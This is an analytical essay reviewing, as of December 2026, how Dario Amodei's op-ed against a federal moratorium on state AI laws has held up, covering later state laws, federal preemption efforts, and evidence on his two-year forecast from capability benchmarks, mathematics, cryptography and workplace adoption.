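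Amodei probably had little influence on the result, since Blackburn would have had the same reasons to withdraw if he had written nothing. The op-ed may still have weakened the claim that the AI industry wanted the ban. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had told Cruz at a hearing in May that it was "very difficult to imagine" complying with 50 different sets of rules, whereas Amodei, a direct competitor, said the ban went too far. A senator's aide could also have used the op-ed without saying so. No one outside the Senate can know what Anthropic's lobbyists achieved in private meetings, and the company declined to comment on them.

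### What the states did next

Amodei had warned that a moratorium would leave the country with neither state laws nor a national policy. By December 2026 Congress had still not passed a general AI law, so he was right to doubt that one would come soon. The states, however, had been active in legislating on AI.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both passed in 2025, require developers of large, advanced models to draw up protocols for preventing catastrophes such as a biological attack or a large-scale hack. In 2026 the Illinois legislature built on them by passing SB 315 almost unanimously. SB 315 adds an independent auditor to check whether a developer is following its own policies, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), another Associated Press report. Apart from the audit, the bill is close to the transparency standard Amodei had asked Congress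 for.

States also restricted how chatbots may interact with children and looked at how employers use AI. Lawmakers, some of them Republican, introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, but the bills tended to be narrower than earlier attempts to hold developers responsible for bias.

The House version of the moratorium would have stopped California, New York and Illinois from enforcing their three laws on advanced models. The version the Senate struck probably would not have, because each state could have turned down its few million dollars and kept enforcing its law, unless the drafting problems that LawAI found had let the Commerce Department reach older broadband grants. Amodei's warning therefore fits the House text much better than the Senate text. He was responding to the House text, since Cruz had not yet released the Senate's.

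It is too early to judge whether the laws on advanced models have made anyone safer. They are meant to prevent rare disasters, and a year or two without one would be likely even if the laws did nothing. They are also weak evidence of the burden on startups, the supporters' main complaint, because they apply only to developers of large, advanced models. California's law also reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, though smaller developers that train such models must still publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents.

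Colorado's AI act would have been a better test of that complaint because it covered ordinary businesses that use AI to make decisions about people, but it never took effect. The state postponed its start to 30 June 2026, and on 14 May Governor Polis signed a replacement based largely on notices. The privacy group EPIC complained that the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Supporters of preemption can fairly say that Colorado's retreat proves the original act was too burdensome. Their opponents can reply that Colorado corrected its own mistake within two years without a ten-year federal ban.

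### Preemption by executive order

Republicans in Congress kept trying to override state AI laws after July. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, promised that "we're still gonna work it". In November, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republicans were circulating new language. When that produced no law, Trump turned to his presidential powers.

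The executive order he signed on 11 December 2025 directed the attorney general to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered a problem. It also revived Cruz's use of broadband money by making states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for BEAD funds not meant for building networks. The White House said it would not target laws that protect children or consumers or prevent fraud.

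A president cannot override a state law by executive order alone, because preemption must rest on a federal statute or on agency rules authorized by one. Congress had just declined to pass such a statute. The order could work only by persuading judges that existing federal law already overrode the state laws, or by frightening states into backing down. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission tried the first approach, asking for comments on a proposed statement that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" wherever it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC answered that the commission has no power to preempt state law.

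Neither approach had publicly achieved much by late 2026. The Associated Press reported in mid-June that the White House had given no sign of suing over a state AI law or withholding money. In late November, Broadband Breakfast mentioned a Justice Department suit over Colorado's original act, alongside one from Elon Musk's company xAI, so the two accounts conflict on whether the administration went to court. Colorado replaced the act before any court ruled, and at the end of November it was still unclear whether a court would accept the administration's theory.

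The lawsuits may have made Colorado move faster, but Polis had disliked parts of the act since the day he signed it, and legislators were discussing an overhaul well before the executive order. The threat seems to have had little effect elsewhere. "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent," said Mary Edly-Allen, the state senator who sponsored SB 315.

### Congress tries a trade

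On 4 June 2026, a year after the op-ed, Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Unlike the moratorium, it paired the override of state rules with a set of federal ones. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, defined as foreseeable and material risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. Breaking the safety rules could cost a company up to $1 million a day.

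In exchange, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. They could still regulate how people and businesses use AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a document from Trahan's office listed the laws the proposal would override, including a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. The advanced-model laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", with state attorneys general helping to enforce the federal version.

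This offer was reasonable by the standard of the op-ed. Amodei had said that a federal transparency rule could replace state ones, and the proposed period was three years rather than ten. It would still have run past June 2027, the end of his two-year window, but national rules would have been in force throughout.

Many people who had opposed the moratorium also rejected the draft. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn the existing floor for state laws into "a federal ceiling". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal plan yet for the safety of advanced models, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed the preemption. Industry and labor groups also objected, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.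 This opposition counts somewhat against Transformer's bet of the previous summer, because the draft largely left child-safety laws for chatbots alone and targeted rules for developers.

AEI had predicted that blocking state laws would push Congress to act. Washington took AI regulation more seriously in 2026, while the state laws were still in place. Bullock dates the change to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model. Days before the Obernolte–Trahan draft appeared, Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. The state laws don't seem to have reduced the pressure on Congress, and Congress could borrow rules from them.

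Obernolte and Trahan proposed a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, all of which the bill itself would cover. It would preserve general laws, protections for minors and rules for businesses that use AI. According to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026), a cabinet secretary could also restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and would have to justify the order if the developer challenged it. Each violation could carry a penalty of up to $10 million per day.

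House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act was still in the Energy and Commerce Committee that month (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to start again.

Democrats, who won the November midterms, will then control both chambers. On 19 November Trahan published a new summary of the bill that calls for "floor preemption", under which the federal law would displace weaker state laws and leave stronger ones in place. This would give Carson much of what he wanted but the moratorium's supporters very little, because a company could still face a different set of stricter rules in every state that chose to write them. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI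 Policy*, expects the patchwork to survive the change of majority but sees a chance of a federal standard. Such a bill would normally need 60 votes in the Senate and the signature of the president, who has spent a year trying to get rid of the state laws it would protect.

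## How the two-year forecast stands in December 2026

*In 10 years, all bets are off* quotes the op-ed's forecast that AI systems "could change the world, fundamentally, within two years". The two years end in June 2027, but the forecast will be hard to judge even then. If the world looks much the same, Amodei can reply that he only said "could". He also gave no measure for "fundamentally" and didn't say whether AI has to have changed the world by that date or only be able to.

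A percentage would have made the forecast easier to judge. If no change occurs, someone who gave it a 70% chance did worse than someone who gave it 20%, but "could" is consistent with either estimate.

The sentence has at least three reasonable readings:

- By June 2027 AI systems will be capable of transforming the world, even if few people have used them that way yet.
- AI will have transformed particular fields, such as mathematics or programming.
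- AI will have transformed the economy and most people's daily lives.

Amodei probably meant something close to a forecast of AI's capabilities. His other forecasts are mostly about what AI will be able to do, and a government worried about dangerous models has to act when the models become capable, well before their effects show up in economic statistics. But most newspaper readers would take "change the world" as a forecast of actual changes in the world.

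### Amodei's other forecasts

Amodei wrote in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that "powerful AI" could arrive as early as 2026. *The Adolescence of Technology* describes such a system as one that can take any action a computer with an internet connection allows, more skillfully than the most capable humans, and can work alone on a task for weeks.

No public model fits that description, and 2026 has less than four weeks left. However, "as early as" made 2026 only the earliest date in a range, and that date has since moved later. In January 2026 Amodei expected AI as capable as all humans within two years, according to Fortune (2026), while Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) gave the timing as "within a year or two". In June Amodei wrote that powerful AI was likely if scaling laws continued for "only a year or two longer". Scaling laws are the observed tendency of models to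 improve predictably as developers use more computing power. The expected wait was therefore still a year or two, as it had been in January. The June version puts the earliest likely date at about June 2027, when the op-ed's two-year window closes.

A five-month slip is small for such a loose range. The forecast about programming is easier to judge because its deadline was short. At a Council on Foreign Relations event in March 2025, Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and "may" be writing essentially all of it in twelve months. Fore (2025), *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, covered the remark for Fortune with a photo caption that changed "may" to "will".

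Six months later, ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* concluded that the forecast had not come true. Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then narrowed this to "on many teams". *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, an analysis by the AI safety group Redwood Research, estimated that AI was writing about 50% of the code that Anthropic's staff added to shared projects. It projected that the company would reach 90% between nine and fifteen months after the forecast. In January 2026, ten months after the forecast, Axios reported that AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products.

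So Amodei's forecast for AI-written code was about four months late for his own company, and even later for programming in general. In June 2026 he claimed only that AI wrote "most of the code at major AI companies".

Redwood Research also tried to score Amodei's forecast, which it read as a 65% chance of success within six months. That left 35% for what actually happened. A forecaster who had put 75% on failure would have given the real outcome about twice as much probability, an advantage of log₂(0.75/0.35), or 1.1 bits. The 75% is an illustration, but Redwood Research put its own advantage at a little over one bit. That is a modest error for a single forecast. The group was more troubled that Amodei had defended the forecast instead of admitting it was late.

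His best-known economic forecast, from May 2025, was that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, or between May 2026 and May 2030. He repeated it in January 2026, again with "one to five years", which extends the window to January 2031. In June he was vaguer, writing that there was "a decent possibility" of significant and lasting job losses. The one-to-five-year forecast can't fail before 2030, and it implies little about June 2027.

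### What AI systems can do

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes the most widely cited measure of their ability. It pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. Models then attempt the same tasks. For each model, METR fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as the time humans need for a task increases. The task length at which that chance is 50% is the model's "time horizon". A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, though the model may finish in minutes.

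The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated the measure with a new and harder set of tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would grow about 3.5-fold (2^(6.5/3.6)) in the 6.5 months left in the op-ed's two-year window, to between three and four working weeks.

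The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data under different assumptions about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

Forecasters have underestimated progress on this measure. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. By March a new Claude model had reached about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* Cotra (2026) called the January forecasts much too conservative. By November the best models had passed 24 hours, although METR had changed the tasks in the meantime.

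A long time horizon doesn't mean a model can do a job. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks are cleaner than real work, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. The people METR times are more like new hires than experienced staff who know the project. When METR added tasks that need judgment to its November tests, the models did much worse. The models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Even so, METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" at this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

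Results from real workplaces show the same weakness. OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its coding agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. On METR's tasks, the best models succeed about as often on work that takes a person many times longer. When the research group Epoch AI tried six leading models on its own staff's work, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of employees.

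The writer Ramez Naam has emphasized this gap the most. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of how long a task can be for models to still succeed 80% of the time. An extrapolation from benchmark scores gave 26.7 hours for the best models in September, 133 times Naam's central estimate of about 12 minutes for real work at OpenAI.

Naam is right that nobody should read METR's chart as a forecast of what AI will do in an office. But 80% is a hard standard for messy work, and some of the failed tasks may have been impossible, as Naam acknowledges. OpenAI's figures are also improving quickly. From March to October, its agents' completion rate doubled from 23% on tasks of two to four hours and rose from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, which could account for part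 of the gain.

Progress may also be speeding up. METR estimated that since October 2025, capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses the redactions and says that much of that evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

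The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, still brought its dates forward because of that estimate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect an AI researcher better than any human researcher to arrive during 2027. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern" and aimed to have a full AI researcher later, by March 2028.

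Read as a prediction about capability, and judged by Amodei's definition of powerful AI, the forecast could still come true on time but is more likely than not to miss its date. Even the AI Futures Project, among the most bullish forecasters, gives a range that includes seven months after the op-ed's window closes. The forecast fares better under a lower standard, such as AI that can alter the security of whole countries.

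### Mathematics, programming and encryption

Mathematics has changed most visibly. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next day. A human guided the approach, but Alpöge said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

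When the op-ed appeared, few people would have predicted that within eighteen months. Mathematical proof also suits AI unusually well, because a computer can check whether a proof is valid. An AI system can try an enormous number of approaches and discard the failures without human review, which it can't do with a legal strategy or a school curriculum.

Programming has some of the same advantage, since a programmer can run code to see if it works. Daily work at the leading AI companies has already changed a lot. According to EconoTimes, the median OpenAI researcher in October used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a 250-day working year. When a survey posed a hypothetical choice, the median researcher was willing to give up 40% of the team's staff to keep the agents.

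The share of code that AI writes is a poorer guide. Redwood Research guessed in 2025 that even if AI wrote 90% of code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies made their discoveries separately. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) names no algorithms and withholds the methods. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies will switch to those standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than planned. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026)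 that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discovery was new and valid.

AI has therefore transformed at least one field, mathematics, and is well on the way to transforming programming, six months before the deadline. If transforming one field is enough, the forecast is already correct. The objection is that Amodei wrote "the world", and most people would not notice a revolution in number theory. The encryption findings are stronger evidence of a change on that scale, because banks, governments and phone companies may all have to replace systems they rely on. How much they have to replace depends on which algorithms the models weakened.

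### Businesses and workers

The economic evidence is much weaker. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup found in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) that 53% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it every day.

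Profits have changed even less. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported that AI had affected their operating profit, the same share as before. METR's time horizons had grown many times over since the op-ed. If greater ability quickly produced economic value, McKinsey's figure should have risen somewhat too. But the figure only counts companies that see an effect, so it would miss a growing effect at companies that already had one.

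These numbers are also hard to reconcile with a collapse in entry-level work. A tool that five in six employees don't use daily has probably not replaced half of junior office jobs, though it could be harming employment in a few occupations without this being visible in a national average.

### The case for slow change

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted this pattern in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published two months before the op-ed. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the slower work of building useful products, and both from adoption, in which people and organizations change how they work. A hospital can buy a diagnostic system in a week, but then has to test it on its own patients, retrain its staff and settle who is liable for mistakes. Factories had electric motors for decades before they gained much from them, because owners first had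 to redesign the buildings and the work around electric power. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades as well.

Their argument could hold even if a model met Amodei's whole definition of powerful AI in June 2027, because a hospital would still have to deal with testing and liability. Kapoor has also stayed skeptical about AI's abilities, telling MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that it was no surprise to see models fall short on open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America.

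The disagreement is about whether AI can do the work of adapting companies to use it. People had to redesign factories around electric motors, but an AI system that worked like a capable employee could learn a company's procedures, rewrite its software and train its staff itself. Epoch AI's test suggests that existing models mostly can't do this. If models learn to, the history of electricity will be a poor guide to how companies adopt AI.

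Slow adoption also gives little protection against harm. A criminal can use AI to break into a bank that hasn't adopted it, and a weakness in encryption affects everyone who relies on it. Narayanan and Kapoor's account fits the benefits of AI better than its dangers, which Amodei gave as his main reason for wanting states free to act.

Other skeptics expect the technology itself to take longer. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. Assuming that it happens this century, the median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). Because the question covers every such occupation, slow progress in just one could delay the date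 by years. The panel also answered before the autumn's results in mathematics.

Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who knows about those results, gave a median date of 2040 for full automation in a debate on 27 November, which Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. So even a prominent skeptic of short timelines thinks something like Amodei's scenario could happen within a few years of Amodei's deadline. This makes Amodei's "could" look reasonable, but it also shows how little he committed himself to by using the word.

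### What to look for by June 2027

A model that met Epoch AI's standard for employees and produced research designs that METR's staff wanted to use would be good evidence for the capability reading. OpenAI's internal figures are another check. Its agents' odds of success on tasks of four to eight hours rose 3.6-fold between March and October 2026. If that rate continues, they will complete about 70% of such tasks by June 2027. A completion rate near 40% would suggest that progress on real work had stalled, regardless of benchmark results.

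The most informative results would come from outside mathematics and programming, in fields where checking an answer is slow or expensive. A drug that AI largely designed and that did well in a large clinical trial would be much stronger evidence for the forecast than another famous proof. If every major success is still one that a computer can verify, the forecast will have come true only in a narrow sense.

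On the economic reading, the forecast comes true only if ordinary statistics can detect a change. US output per hour has grown by about 2% a year since the Second World War, and by about 3% a year in the computer boom around 2000. Sustained growth of 4% or more, or a sharp fall in hiring of new graduates across many professions, would support Amodei. If fewer than a quarter of employees still use AI daily at work and McKinsey's share of companies stays near 37%, the forecast will have failed on this reading. Official productivity figures for spring 2027 will not appear until late that summer, and statisticians will revise them for years.
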